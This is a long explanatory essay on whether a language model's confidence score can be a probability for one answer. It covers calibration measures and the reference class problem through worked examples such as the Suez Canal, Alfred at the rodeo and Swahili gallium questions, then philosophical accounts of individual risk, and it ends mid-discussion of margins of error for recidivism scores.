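# Single-case probabilities and the reference class problem for machine confidence

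## What a confidence score says and what calibration checks

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes answer questions incorrectly, and a wrong answer often reads just like a right one. Researchers therefore attach a confidence to each answer, a number from 0 to 1 (or a percentage) that expresses how likely the answer is to be correct. They usually test these numbers for calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days with a 70% forecast, 20% of the days with a 20% forecast, and so on. The test compares confidence with how often answers are correct over many cases, while a person who consults a model usually cares about only one case.

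Suppose someone asks a model what year the Suez Canal opened, and it answers 1869 with 70% confidence. On its face, the 70% is a single-case probability, meaning that it applies to one particular claim rather than to a kind of claim.

### Where the number comes from

The simplest way to get a model's confidence score is to ask for it. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models and asked for a confidence score with each answer, as a whole number from 0 to 100. The prompt defined 100 as complete certainty, 50 as a coin flip, and 25 as a random guess among the four options.

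Measuring token probability requires access to the model's calculations. A model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and before each one it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in the answer gives the probability of the whole answer, so two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.5 give 0.45. This product shrinks as answers get longer, so researchers often use the geometric mean instead, which here is the square root of 0.45, or about 0.67. Both figures apply to a particular string of text, so "1869" and "It opened in 1869" compete for probability even though they make the same claim.

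Another way to get a confidence score is to ask the same question repeatedly and count the answers. If seven out of ten are 1869, the confidence in that answer is its vote share, 0.7. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) traces this method through a large literature on sampling and agreement.

These methods can give different scores for the same answer, and so can a single method when the prompt changes. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers that five openly available models had given to four sets of questions and measured the answers' token probabilities, changing only the text that came before them. The average token score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally asked for a guess and a probability. The share of correct answers and the confidences that the models had stated in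 words were the same in both cases. Stated confidences are generated text like the rest of the reply, and as Lin and colleagues point out, they may match the share of correct answers over many questions without reflecting the model's internal state on any particular one.

### Calibration, ECE and the Brier score

Calibration can be checked for a number from any of these sources. Write c for the confidence in an answer and Y for the outcome, 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. The model is calibrated if, for every value p that it uses,

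Pr(Y = 1 | c = p) = p.

A model is calibrated if a share p of the answers it gives with confidence p is correct. Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) applied this criterion to rain forecasts. The "Pr" in the formula is a frequency over a collection of answers, which is why *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) calls calibration a population-level property. Its example is a model that always gives 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. This model is perfectly calibrated, although nobody can tell in advance which of its answers are right.

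Real models miss the mark by some amount, and the expected calibration error (ECE) measures how much. It groups answers into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|.

Suppose a model gives five answers with confidence 0.9 and five with confidence 0.6, and four in each group are correct. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.1 and 0.2, and each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.15. This result depends on the choice of bins. If all ten answers are in one bin, the average confidence is 0.75, the accuracy is 0.8, and the ECE falls to 0.05, because overconfidence in one group partly cancels underconfidence in the other.

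The Brier score does without bins. It is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, so lower is better:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (c − Y)².

In the same ten answers, the squared error is 0.01 for a correct answer at 0.9 and 0.81 for a wrong one, and 0.16 for a correct answer at 0.6 and 0.36 for a wrong one. The errors add up to 1.85, so the score, which is their average, is 0.185. The meteorologist Glenn Brier wanted a score that would give forecasters no reason to misstate their probabilities, and squaring achieves that. If someone's credence, or degree of belief, in an answer is q and they report p, their expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Only the first term depends on the report, and it is zero when p = q. Someone with credence 0.7 expects a score of 0.21 from reporting 0.7 and 0.30 from claiming certainty. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms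 of Probability*, warned that a forecaster is "fooling nobody but himself" if he tries to beat the scoring system by forecasting only zeros and ones.

Developers seldom publish these figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense read the public reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found that none reported calibration. Outside researchers have measured it, sometimes on very hard material. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least an even chance of settling, and state a probability of success for each. After an audit, 87 conjectures remained. The average stated probability was 0.617, but the model settled only nine, or 10.3%. The ECE was 0.513. The Brier score was 0.351, worse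 than the 0.25 it would have received for stating 0.5 on every conjecture. Models are also overconfident in question answering, though less severely. In one test condition in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6-sol gave 123 answers a confidence of 90% or more. Its average confidence in those answers was 98.5%, but 82.9% were correct.

The conjecture figures are forecasts of success on a future task, whereas the 70% for the Suez Canal is a rating of an answer already written. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) treats these as separate quantities because a rating made after answering can draw on the reasoning and the answer itself. One result in the conjecture data is relevant to both. The model gave a probability of 0.9 to exactly one conjecture, and failed to settle it. In the ECE, this counts as a gap of 0.9 in a bin of one. But the failure is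 very weak evidence that 0.9 was the wrong number for that conjecture, because a well-founded 90% forecast also fails one time in ten.

### Three calibrated forecasters

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions about dates, including the one about the Suez Canal. Half concern well-known events, and the model gets 450 of those 500 right. The other half concern obscure events, and it gets 250 right, for a total of 700 correct answers. Three forecasters each assign a confidence to every answer.

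Three forecasters can give different confidence scores to the same 1,000 answers, 700 of which are correct, and all be calibrated. A flat forecaster gives every answer 0.7. A sorting forecaster can tell well-known events from obscure ones. It gives 0.9 to the 500 answers about well-known events, of which 450 are correct, and 0.5 to the 500 about obscure events, of which 250 are correct. The last forecaster has the answer key, so it gives 1 to the 700 correct answers and 0 to the 300 wrong ones.

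The canal opened in 1869, so the model's answer is one of the correct ones.

| Forecaster | Confidence in "1869" | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.7 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Sorting | 0.9 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Answer key | 1 | 0 | 0 |

All three forecasters have zero calibration error, so calibration gives no basis for choosing between their three numbers. Their Brier scores do differ. The flat forecaster's penalty is 0.09 for each of 700 correct answers and 0.49 for each of 300 wrong ones, which averages to 0.21. The sorting forecaster averages 0.09 on the well-known events and 0.25 on the obscure ones, for an overall score of 0.17, and the answer key scores 0.

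Foster and Hart (2023), in *Calibeating*, explain the difference with a similar pair of rain forecasters, in a place where it rains every other day. One always says 50%; the other alternates between 100% and 0% and is always right. Both are calibrated in the long run, but the first has a Brier score of 0.25 and the second a score of 0. Foster and Hart split the Brier score into two parts that sum to it. The calibration part is the average squared gap between each forecast value and the observed frequency among cases given that forecast. The refinement part is the variance of outcomes among cases with the same forecast, and it shrinks as a forecaster gets better at grouping similar cases. (In the ten answers above, the parts are 0.025 and 0.16.) For the flat and the sorting forecaster, the calibration part is zero, so their whole score is refinement. Foster and Hart also cite a 1998 theorem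 of Foster and Vohra, which shows that a randomized procedure can produce calibrated forecasts in the long run without any knowledge of meteorology, whatever the weather does.

A real model can come close to the flat forecaster. Finlay and colleagues used several methods to train a 30-billion-parameter model to state its confidence, and tested the results on 1,000 mathematics problems. With a method called CoCA-lite, the model answered 82.8% of the problems correctly and had an ECE of only 0.023, but its confidence scores hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Its Brier score was 0.143, slightly worse than the 0.142 it would have scored with a constant confidence of 0.828. In a random pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, the correct one had the higher confidence 50.8% of the time, counting ties as half. CALIBER, the researchers' own method, had almost the same ECE, 0.022,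 but it ordered such pairs correctly 79.7% of the time and had a Brier score of 0.115.

So the Brier score is the better guide to which forecaster to consult. But a better score doesn't make the sorting forecaster's 0.9 the real probability that "1869" is correct, with the flat forecaster's 0.7 a blurred version of it, because a third forecaster can score better still with a different number. Suppose that half of the well-known events are openings of canals, bridges and railways, and that the model gets 200 of those 250 right and all of the other 250. A forecaster that separates out the openings gives them 0.8, the other well-known events 1 and the obscure ones 0.5. It is calibrated, and its Brier score is 0.165, slightly better than the sorting forecaster's. Yet "1869" is correct, and this forecaster's confidence in it is 0.8, which is further from the truth than the sorting forecaster's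 0.9.

One question belongs to many groups with different success rates, a difficulty that philosophers call the reference class problem. Splitting the groups further eventually leaves one question in each, where the success rate is either 0 or 1, so it does not settle on a probability in between. A forecaster who reported these rates would have to know already which answers were correct.

Calibration does not detect what machine-learning researchers call the grouping loss, the error that comes from giving one number to cases with different probabilities. In *Beyond calibration*, Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) describe a calibrated classifier that gives a group of patients a cancer risk of 0.6, although everyone in one subgroup has cancer and only 20% of another subgroup do. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) applies the idea to language models and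 looks at how error rates vary among subgroups of answers with the same confidence. The Brier score includes this loss but does not show how large it is. Perez-Lebel and colleagues note that a classifier with a score of 0.15 might have the best possible probabilities for a very noisy problem, or poor ones for a problem with hardly any noise.

Their definition compares a forecast with the "true" probability of the outcome given the features of the case, so the result depends on which features count. If the only feature is whether an event is well known, the true probability for "1869" is 0.9, and the flat forecaster's grouping loss is 0.04, the difference between 0.21 and 0.17. If the features identify the individual question and answer, the true probability is 1 and the loss is the full 0.21. Dawid doubted that there was a fact of the matter. He thought forecasts should rarely be read as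 estimates of an underlying objective probability, and he did not expect different forecasters to agree on which days were alike in all relevant respects.

The person who asked about the canal received a confidence score of 70%. Different forecasters, all perfectly calibrated, would have said 70%, 80%, 90% or 100%. What does 70% mean for this one answer?

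## How one case comes to have several probabilities

Each of the four numbers for the Suez Canal answer is the success rate of a group that contains it: all 1,000 answers, the openings, the well-known events, or the correct answers. A group is called a reference class when its success rate is used as the probability for one of its members. The openings are part of the well-known events, which are part of the whole set, so someone could propose always using the smallest class. But often two classes only partly overlap, and nobody has data on the cases that belong to both.

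### Alfred at the rodeo

The usual illustration comes from the philosophy of law. L. Jonathan Cohen published it in 1977, and *The rational impermissibility of accepting (some) racial generalizations* (Bolinger 2018) retells it. There are 500 people in the stands, but the organizers sold only 25 admissions. People paid in cash and got no tickets, so there is no further evidence about any of them. Alfred is in the stands, and the probability that he did not pay is 0.95. A civil court normally needs only a balance of probabilities, yet it seems wrong to fine Alfred on this evidence alone.

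Bolinger's paper is mostly about whether a high probability is enough to treat a claim as settled. In an appendix, Bolinger questions the probability itself, which looks obvious only because the story mentions a single group. In a more detailed version, 1,000 people attend and ten of them pay. Ten of the attendees are former boy scouts, three are Canadians, and Alfred is both.

| Class that includes Alfred | Members | Did not pay | Probability that Alfred did not pay |
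|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the stands | 1,000 | 990 | 0.99 |
| Former boy scouts | 10 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Canadians | 3 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Canadian former boy scouts | unknown | unknown | unknown |

All three frequencies are correct, and Alfred belongs to all three classes. Anyone who puts the probability at 0.99 therefore needs a reason to treat his presence in the stands, rather than his scouting or nationality, as the relevant fact. There is no figure for Canadian former scouts, the natural class to look up, and it cannot be calculated from the other three figures.

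The probabilities in the table do restrict the share of non-payers among Canadian former scouts, but only because the numbers happen to be small. Nine former scouts and two Canadians paid, but only ten people paid in total, so at least one of them is a Canadian former scout. If Alfred is the only Canadian former scout in the stands, he must have paid. If there are others, the share of non-payers among them is 0, 1/3 or 1/2. One more payer would remove this restriction. The first probability in the table would be 0.989 instead of 0.99, the other two would stay the same, and the share among Canadian former scouts could be as low as 0 or as high as 1.

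### A question in Swahili about gallium

A language model's answers raise the same difficulty. Suppose someone asks a model, in Swahili, for the melting point of gallium, and it answers 29.8 °C. When its developer tested it on thousands of questions, it got 80% right overall, 90% right in chemistry and 60% right in Swahili. None of the chemistry questions were in Swahili.

The missing figure depends on why the model does badly in Swahili. Perhaps the Swahili test questions were mostly about local history, a subject the model does poorly on in any language. Then the language does little harm, and 90% is the better guide. If the model often misreads Swahili, 60% is better. The model could also score below 60%, for example if its training data included very little chemistry written in Swahili. A larger test of the same kind would make the 90% and 60% figures more precise, but it wouldn't show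 which explanation is right.

One can combine the two rates by making an assumption. Suppose that subject and language are independent of each other among the correct answers, and also among the wrong ones. Then the odds of a correct answer (the probability for, divided by the probability against) combine by a simple rule:

odds for Swahili chemistry = (odds for chemistry × odds for Swahili) / overall odds.

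Multiplying the odds for chemistry (9) by the odds for Swahili (1.5) and dividing by the overall odds (4) gives odds of 3.375, or a probability of 0.77. This is a fourth probability for the gallium answer. It is only as good as the assumption behind it, and the developer would need the Swahili chemistry questions that the test left out to check that assumption.

### Rules for choosing a class

The English logician John Venn described the problem in the nineteenth century. *Reviving Frequentism* (Hubert, 2020) recounts his example, the probability that John Smith, aged 50, would die at 61. Finding this probability requires comparing Smith with similar people, but he has countless properties and so resembles different people in different ways. Venn and Hans Reichenbach, who named the problem, were both frequentists, meaning that they identified probabilities with frequencies. Hubert points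 out that they raised the problem as a difficulty for single-case probabilities, although philosophers now usually cite it against frequentism.

Reichenbach proposed using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. For the canal answer, that class is the openings, which gives a probability of 0.8. For Alfred, the rule excludes the whole crowd but does not settle whether to use scouts or Canadians, because neither class contains the other. Narrower classes also fit the case better but have less data, which makes their statistics less reliable. If a model is right 90% of the time on some kind of question, its success rate in a random sample of 1,000 will typically be off by about one percentage point, and in a sample of ten by more than nine. The rule does not specify how much reliability to give up for a closer fit.

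It also needs some limit on what counts as a class. In the class of everyone who paid, plus Alfred, at most one of the ten or eleven people did not pay, so the frequency of non-payment is no higher than 0.09. In the class of everyone who did not pay, plus Alfred, it is at least 0.998. Both classes are absurd, but they contain Alfred and have excellent statistics. Bolinger mentions two ways people ordinarily justify a class. The first is a natural property, which makes it sensible to sort gemstones into green and blue, but not by "grue", a contrived color that philosophers define by mixing the two. The second is a causal connection. Doctors consider the size and shape of a growth but ignore that it was discovered on a Tuesday, because they know something about how tumors develop. For the gallium answer, the equivalent would be knowing what causes the model's mistakes.

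Wesley Salmon wanted a class that is homogeneous, which means that no further relevant division of it would change the frequency. If Swahili chemistry questions were such a class, the model would do equally well on the long and short ones, and on the easy and hard ones. One then takes the broadest homogeneous class, to keep as much data as possible. This standard describes a good class well, but nobody can establish that a class meets it. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) notes in a footnote that a requirement on all possible divisions cannot be checked with finite data and computation. Just 20 yes-or-no features of a question produce 1,048,576 combinations, far more than any developer has test questions. The division into right and wrong answers also cannot count as relevant, because then the only homogeneous classes would be those with a frequency of 0 or 1.

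Henry Kyburg dealt with competing classes more directly. He used data about each class to give an interval for its frequency, and counted two classes as conflicting if neither interval lies inside the other. If two classes conflict and one is part of the other, the smaller class prevails; if they don't conflict, the class with the more precise interval does. If conflicts remain, the probability is the shortest interval that covers all the remaining intervals. For Alfred, the scouts and the Canadians both prevail over the crowd but not over each other, so the probability is the interval from 0.10 to 0.33. For the gallium answer, it is the interval from 0.6 to 0.9.

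Reporting an interval is more candid than making an arbitrary choice, but "between 60% and 90%" doesn't help someone who will rely on the melting point only if it is at least 75% likely to be right. The frequency in the overlap may also fall outside the interval. Among Canadian former scouts, it must be 0, 1/3 or 1/2, and two of those values are outside Kyburg's range.

Computer scientists have turned the choice of a class into a search problem. In *Personalized Prediction By Learning Halfspace Reference Classes Under Well-Behaved Distribution* (2025), an algorithm receives labeled examples and one individual. It must search a permitted collection for a class that includes the individual and in which nearly every member has the outcome. The paper cites a 2020 result by Juba and Li that there is no efficient way to learn such a class if the collection can express conjunctions, such as "in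 Swahili and about chemistry". The gallium question calls for classes of this kind. Even a successful search might not settle the individual's probability, because one individual can belong, as Alfred does, both to a class where nearly everyone has the outcome and to another where almost nobody does.

### Hájek's argument that everyone has the problem

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the reference class problem is not confined to frequentism. On the classical account, a probability depends on which possibilities we count as equal. On the logical account it depends on which evidence we start from, and on the propensity account it depends on which physical set-up we consider. Some accounts avoid the problem, such as the most permissive view of personal probability, which allows any credences that are consistent with one another. But on that view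 a credence of 0.99 that Alfred did not pay is as good as one of 0.10, and it is hard to see why either should guide anyone's decisions. Hájek calls such accounts "no-theory" theories, and argues that any account informative enough to guide belief will have a reference class problem of its own.

The same dispute has come up over probabilities for individual cases, which one proposal treats as credences rather than propensities. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) replies that this leaves open the main question of which objective considerations should constrain the credences. If frequencies should constrain them, someone still has to choose the reference class.

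Hájek separates two versions of the problem. The metaphysical version asks whether there is any fact about which number is the probability that Alfred did not pay. The epistemological version asks which number a person should use. Hájek's answer to the metaphysical question is to take conditional probability as basic. Textbooks usually start with plain probabilities and define the conditional kind from them:

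P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B).

Hájek treats conditional probability as basic, so every probability is the probability of one thing given another. Alfred then has a probability of 0.99 given that he was in the stands, 0.10 given that he was a scout in the stands, and 0.33 given that he was a Canadian in the stands. These probabilities do not contradict each other, because each depends on a different condition. A question about Alfred's probability is incomplete unless it states the condition.

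Hájek concedes that the epistemological problem remains. If an usher challenges people only when they probably did not pay, one of these numbers would lead him to challenge Alfred and the other two would not. Rudolf Carnap advised using all of one's evidence, which here means conditioning on Alfred being a Canadian former scout in the stands, but this does not supply the frequency of payment among such people. One can fill this gap with an assumption, as with the 0.77 for gallium, but the probability then depends on the assumption as well as the evidence.

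Hubert offers a frequentist reply, in which a probability is the long-run frequency that the laws of physics produce from almost all starting conditions. The physics of coins and tossing determines how a series of tosses would continue, so nobody has to choose a class by judging which tosses are similar. Hubert claims that this solves the metaphysical problem, and the claim has some force for gambling devices. But Hubert acknowledges that, for most complicated systems, nobody can in practice derive such frequencies from the theory. A language model's success rate on Swahili chemistry can't be derived from physics, so the account doesn't help a person with the gallium answer.

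*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) goes further and denies that the reference class problem is a problem. It argues that the metaphysical version arises only for theories that claim one true probability for each event. It treats probabilities as the predictions of models, so there is nothing puzzling about different models giving Alfred different probabilities. This is close to Hájek's own answer to the metaphysical question, but the two disagree about how much of the problem remains. If one model gives the gallium answer 0.9 and another gives it 0.6, a long record of predictions may show which model is better overall, but it need not show which is better on chemistry questions in Swahili. Someone deciding whether to use 29.8 °C still has two probabilities to choose between, and so still faces the epistemological problem.

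### Do calibrated scores mean the same thing?

Writers on algorithmic fairness have often made claims that depend on a solution to the reference class problem. They write about risk scores, such as estimates of how likely someone is to default on a loan or commit another crime. Many of them want the scores to be calibrated within groups, so that among people with a score of 0.8, 80% of black people and 80% of white people go on to have the outcome. Brian Hedden defends this requirement by arguing that it gives a score the same value as evidence whichever group a person belongs to. Otherwise, someone reading the scores would have to believe different things about two people with the same score because of their race. Robert Long adds that acting on miscalibrated scores amounts to applying the wrong decision threshold to some people.

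In *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, Hu (2024) calls this the Same Meaning picture and argues that it involves a reference class fallacy. Her example is an algorithm that gives scores out of ten. The table shows how many people with a score of 8 have the outcome in each of eight groups of equal size.

| People with a score of 8 | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% |
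| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% |

Each row averages 80%, so the scores are calibrated by race, by age and by the two together. They are not calibrated by sex, because the rate is 92.5% for men and 67.5% for women. Emily is white, 20 years old and has a score of 8. Her chance of the outcome is 80% as a white person or as a 20-year-old, 67.5% as a woman, and 70% as a 20-year-old white woman. Someone can learn what Emily's score means from calibration by race only if race is the right reference class for her, and Hu finds no argument for that in Hedden or Long. The score would mean the same thing for everybody only if the calibrated groups included the right class for every person scored.

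A predictor can be calibrated in every group only if it never makes a mistake. Suppose ten people have a score of 0.8 and eight of them have the outcome. Those eight form a group with a rate of 100% and the other two form a group with a rate of 0%, so 0.8 is wrong for both groups. The same division works for any score strictly between 0 and 1, so a predictor that is calibrated in every group can use only 0 and 1. Those scores must always be right, because any people it got wrong would form a group in which it was not calibrated.

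Nobody could pick out those two people in advance, so a defender of calibration might reasonably ignore this group. Emily's case therefore matters more to the argument than the proof does, because race, age and sex define ordinary groups, and a judge or a lender often knows all three. Calibrating on a large collection of overlapping groups, which researchers call multicalibration, would catch the failure in her case. But Hu thinks multicalibration makes progress only to the extent that it comes closer to solving the reference class problem.

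She adds that we can know calibration gives scores the same meaning only if we know that the calibrated groups include the right classes. But anyone with a general method for finding those classes could look up each person's frequency directly and would not need calibration's assurance.

Defenders of calibration can fall back on the group-level claim that a man and a woman drawn at random from those with the same score have, on average, the same probability of the outcome. Hu agrees that this is true of calibrated scores but answers that it is little comfort to the individuals. Hedden, however, is concerned with unfairness to individuals because of their group membership. Hu replies that an algorithm which combines many features does not treat Emily *as* a white person or *as* a woman, and that calibration statistics cannot show which of her group memberships was the reason she was treated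 badly.

The best reply, I would have thought, is one that takes its cue from Hájek.

Calibration by race guarantees that, for a reader who knows only a person's score, learning the person's race does not change the probability. "The same meaning" is then shorthand for "the same probability given the score and the race", and 80% is the right number for Emily if the judge sees nothing else. Hu anticipates part of this reply when she says that limited information forces people to settle on some class but does not make it a good one. The reply does preserve a true claim from the Same Meaning picture, but it makes the meaning depend on what the reader knows, since the number for Emily becomes 70% once the judge learns that she is a 20-year-old woman.

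The same holds for a model's confidence. Suppose a model gives many answers a confidence of 0.8, with equal numbers from four kinds of question. It gets 90% of English chemistry questions right, 70% of Swahili chemistry questions, 70% of other English questions and 90% of other Swahili questions. Its 0.8 is calibrated for chemistry, for other subjects, for English and for Swahili, because it is right 80% of the time in each. A user who knows only that the gallium question is about chemistry, or only that it is in Swahili, should accept 0.8 as the probability that the answer is right. The person who asked the question knows both facts, and the model gets only 70% of Swahili chemistry questions right.

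## Whether an individual case has a probability at all

The model's 70% success rate on Swahili chemistry questions is still a fact about many answers, and narrowing the class to, say, Swahili questions about melting points would only make it a fact about fewer. Philosophers and statisticians disagree about whether a single case has any probability of its own. Most of their debate is about people, for example whether a particular woman will get breast cancer or a particular prisoner will reoffend if released. Dawid (2018), in *On Individual Risk*, divides the theories into "groupist" ones, which start from collections of cases, and "individualist" ones, which start from the single case.

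### Five accounts of the probability of one event

Richard von Mises built a mathematical theory of probability on frequencies and refused to apply it to single cases. For him, a probability of death belongs to a class, such as insured men aged 41 in one country, and means nothing for one of those men, however much a doctor knows about his health. The probability is the limit that the share of deaths among the first N cases is assumed to approach as N grows. Nobody can observe an infinite sequence, so the limit remains an assumption. It also puts no restriction on any one case. Reversing the results of the first million tosses of a coin, for example, would not change the limit. People do use the frequency of heads as the probability for the next toss, and Dawid thinks they may if all the tosses are alike in every relevant respect, a condition that is plausible for coins but not for people.

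To give a single toss a probability, Karl Popper proposed in 1959 that probability is a propensity, a tendency of a physical set-up to produce an outcome, much as arsenic has a tendency to kill even if nobody swallows it. A die thrown twice and then melted down has no long-run frequency of sixes, but on this view each throw still had a probability of landing six. However, Dawid sees little guidance on how to assess a propensity except by looking at frequencies, and some propensity theorists define it through repeated trials, which gives up on single-case probability.

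Paul Humphreys raised another difficulty in 1985. From a model's error rates and the share of its questions in Swahili, one can calculate the probability that a wrong answer came from a Swahili question. But a wrong answer has no tendency to make its question Swahili, since the question came first. This suggests that propensities do not obey the usual laws of probability. According to Hájek (2023), in *Notes to Interpretations of Probability*, Donald Gillies denies that the paradox forces this conclusion.

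Other philosophers speak of objective chance. David Lewis connected chance to belief in 1980 with what he called the Principal Principle. If C stands for a reasonable person's initial credences and E for any admissible evidence, then

C(A | the chance of A is x, and E) = x.

Someone who learns that a coin has a 0.6 chance of landing heads should have a credence of 0.6 in heads, even if they also know how it landed yesterday. That credence should change if they learn how this toss landed, so the result is inadmissible evidence. "Admissible" has proved difficult to define precisely for all cases.

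Dawid objects that the principle explains how to use a chance but not how to find one. It also doesn't single out chance, because other numbers can guide belief in the same way. For the gallium answer, the 90% for chemistry and the 60% for Swahili both do this, each for someone who knows nothing else about the question. Dawid calls such a number an expert assignment, and one event can have several.

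Harold Jeffreys and Rudolf Carnap treated probability as a matter of logic. On their view, a body of evidence supports a claim to a definite degree, so everyone with the same evidence about the gallium answer should reach the same number. Dawid knows of no routine, unambiguous way to calculate this number. It is also unclear which evidence to include because, as Hájek points out, judging what is relevant already requires probabilities.

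Bruno de Finetti held that a probability is a person's degree of belief. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if it rains tomorrow. If someone would be equally willing to buy or sell the ticket at 40 cents, their personal probability of rain is 40%. This works for any single event, and the value is never unknown, because a person who has to bet must name a price. But two forecasters can name different prices without either being mistaken, so a patient who asks a surgeon for the risk of an operation learns only what odds that surgeon would accept.

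### When a group frequency applies to one member

De Finetti also found a way to connect personal probabilities with frequencies. A person's probabilities for sequences of coin tosses are exchangeable if the order of the results makes no difference, so that HHT, HTH and THH are equally probable. This is a weaker condition than independence. If the tosses were independent and the probability of heads were known, 75 heads in the first 100 would be no reason to change one's mind about the next toss.

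De Finetti proved that a person with exchangeable judgments about an endless sequence must be certain that the frequency of heads will approach some limit p. If they learned p, they would have to treat the tosses as independent, each with probability p of heads. Before they learn it, their probability for any particular sequence with k heads in n tosses is an average over the possible values of p,

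Pr(sequence) = ∫ pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dF(p),

where F describes their beliefs about p. If they start by treating all values of p as equally likely, their probability of heads is 1/2 on the first toss and 76/102, or about 0.745, after 75 heads in 100.

So a person who judges the members of a group exchangeable and knows the group frequency can use it as the probability for one member, which von Mises did not allow. The cases don't have to be identical. Dawid gives the example of a large group of students about to sit an examination. An assessor may know that some are geniuses and others dunces, but if she can't tell which are which, she can still treat their results as exchangeable. If she then learns that 20% of the group will fail, her probability that a student named Karl will fail is 0.2.

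If she finds out that Karl is particularly bright, she will still expect 20% of the group to fail, but she can no longer use 0.2 as Karl's probability of failing. Her earlier judgment was correct given the information she had, but the new information has removed the basis for it. Similarly, reading a question may be enough to remove the basis for using a model's overall success rate as the probability that it will answer that question correctly.

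### Karl and the Statistics examination

Dawid then lets the students sit many examinations. The assessor knows that students differ in ability and papers in difficulty, but at first she cannot tell one student or one paper from another. She wants to estimate the risk that Karl will fail Statistics. Suppose that Karl fails 10% of his other examinations, and that 40% of the other students fail Statistics. She regards Karl's results as exchangeable across papers, and the students' results in Statistics as exchangeable too, so 0.1 and 0.4 are both legitimate answers, each for someone who knows only that frequency. If she knows both frequencies and everyone else's results, she ought to combine what the results show about Karl's ability and the paper's difficulty. Mathematicians showed in the early 1980s that this is possible in principle, but Dawid describes it as highly non-trivial to carry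 out.

This resembles the missing figure for Swahili chemistry, except that Karl can retake the examination. Suppose he can retake it without limit, his attempts are exchangeable, and he fails a quarter of them in the long run. More data about other students and other papers would not change this figure, so it looks like Karl's true risk.

Dawid next supposes that each pass raises Karl's confidence and each failure lowers it. He models this with an urn holding one red ball, for a pass, and one green ball, for a failure. For each attempt, someone draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same color. The draws affect one another but are still exchangeable. For example, the probability of red, red, green is 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and the probability of red, green, red is 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 = 1/12. The share of red balls drawn therefore approaches a limit, by de Finetti's theorem.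 At the start, however, that limit is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and luck in the early draws largely determines its value.

A long-run failure rate of a quarter would then depend partly on how Karl's first few attempts went. It would be odd to call that rate his risk on the first attempt, when his chance under the urn model was 1/2. Someone who only has to bet doesn't need to choose between the two numbers, because the average of the possible long-run rates is also 1/2, and the two ways of calculating the odds still agree after every draw. But Karl's attempts are not actually draws from an urn. The 1/2 for his first attempt describes the assessor's opinion of him, and Dawid leaves open what "the risk" is.

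### Angelina Jolie and "deep" risk

In 2013 the actress Angelina Jolie wrote in the *New York Times* about her preventive double mastectomy. She carried a faulty BRCA1 gene, and her doctors estimated that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer, "although the risk is different in the case of each woman." Dawid traces the figure to the website of Myriad Genetics, which put the risk by age 70 for people with a BRCA1 or BRCA2 mutation at "up to 87%." The number describes a group, and "up to" suggests the top of a range, but Jolie appears to have read the figure as a fact about herself.

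Imrey and Dawid (2014), in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*, call such a number an individualized risk, meaning the frequency in a group of people who resemble the person in chosen respects. An individual risk, by contrast, would be the person's own and could differ from that of everyone else in the group.

Adding detail might turn an individualized risk into an individual one if the risk eventually settled down, but Dawid sees no clear reason why it should and little evidence that it does. He considers the risk that a man named Sam will die in the next 12 months. We can match Sam with people of his age and sex, then with those who also smoke as much as he does, and so on. If the death rate approached a fixed value as we added details, that value would be Sam's "deep" risk, conditional on everything there is to know about him. Evidence of this would be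 hard to collect, because every added detail shrinks the group, as it did with the groups of questions, until only Sam is left.

Even a coin may have no deep probability between 0 and 1. With exact knowledge of the molecules in the thumb, the coin, the table and the air, a physicist could perhaps predict the toss perfectly, quantum effects aside. Dawid has some sympathy for the objection that this takes "everything" too literally. The probability of heads might stay the same as ordinary details are added, and move to 0 or 1 only when the details reach the level of molecules. But even if this is true of coins, that is no reason to think it is also true of Sam.

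Dawid settles on a version of personal probability. To judge whether Cain, a prisoner up for parole, will commit a violent act, he would consider everything he knew about Cain and other people, then name the odds at which he would bet on it. He says of objective individual risks that "there are no such things!", so his odds should not be judged by how close they come to Cain's objective risk. Anyone who doubts his judgment can instead compare his past forecasts with what happened.

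### Can one person's risk have a margin of error?

Courts and parole boards use statistical instruments to estimate the risk that an offender will be violent again. One of them, the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, sorts offenders into nine categories. In the data that Imrey and Dawid examine, 41 of the 116 people in the fifth category, or 35%, reoffended. Hart, Michie and Cooke argued in 2007 that the margins of error for individuals made such results "virtually meaningless." They used a standard formula to calculate a confidence interval of 27% to 44% for the category. They then put a sample size of 1 into the same formula, kept the 35%, and obtained an interval of 3% to 91% for each person.

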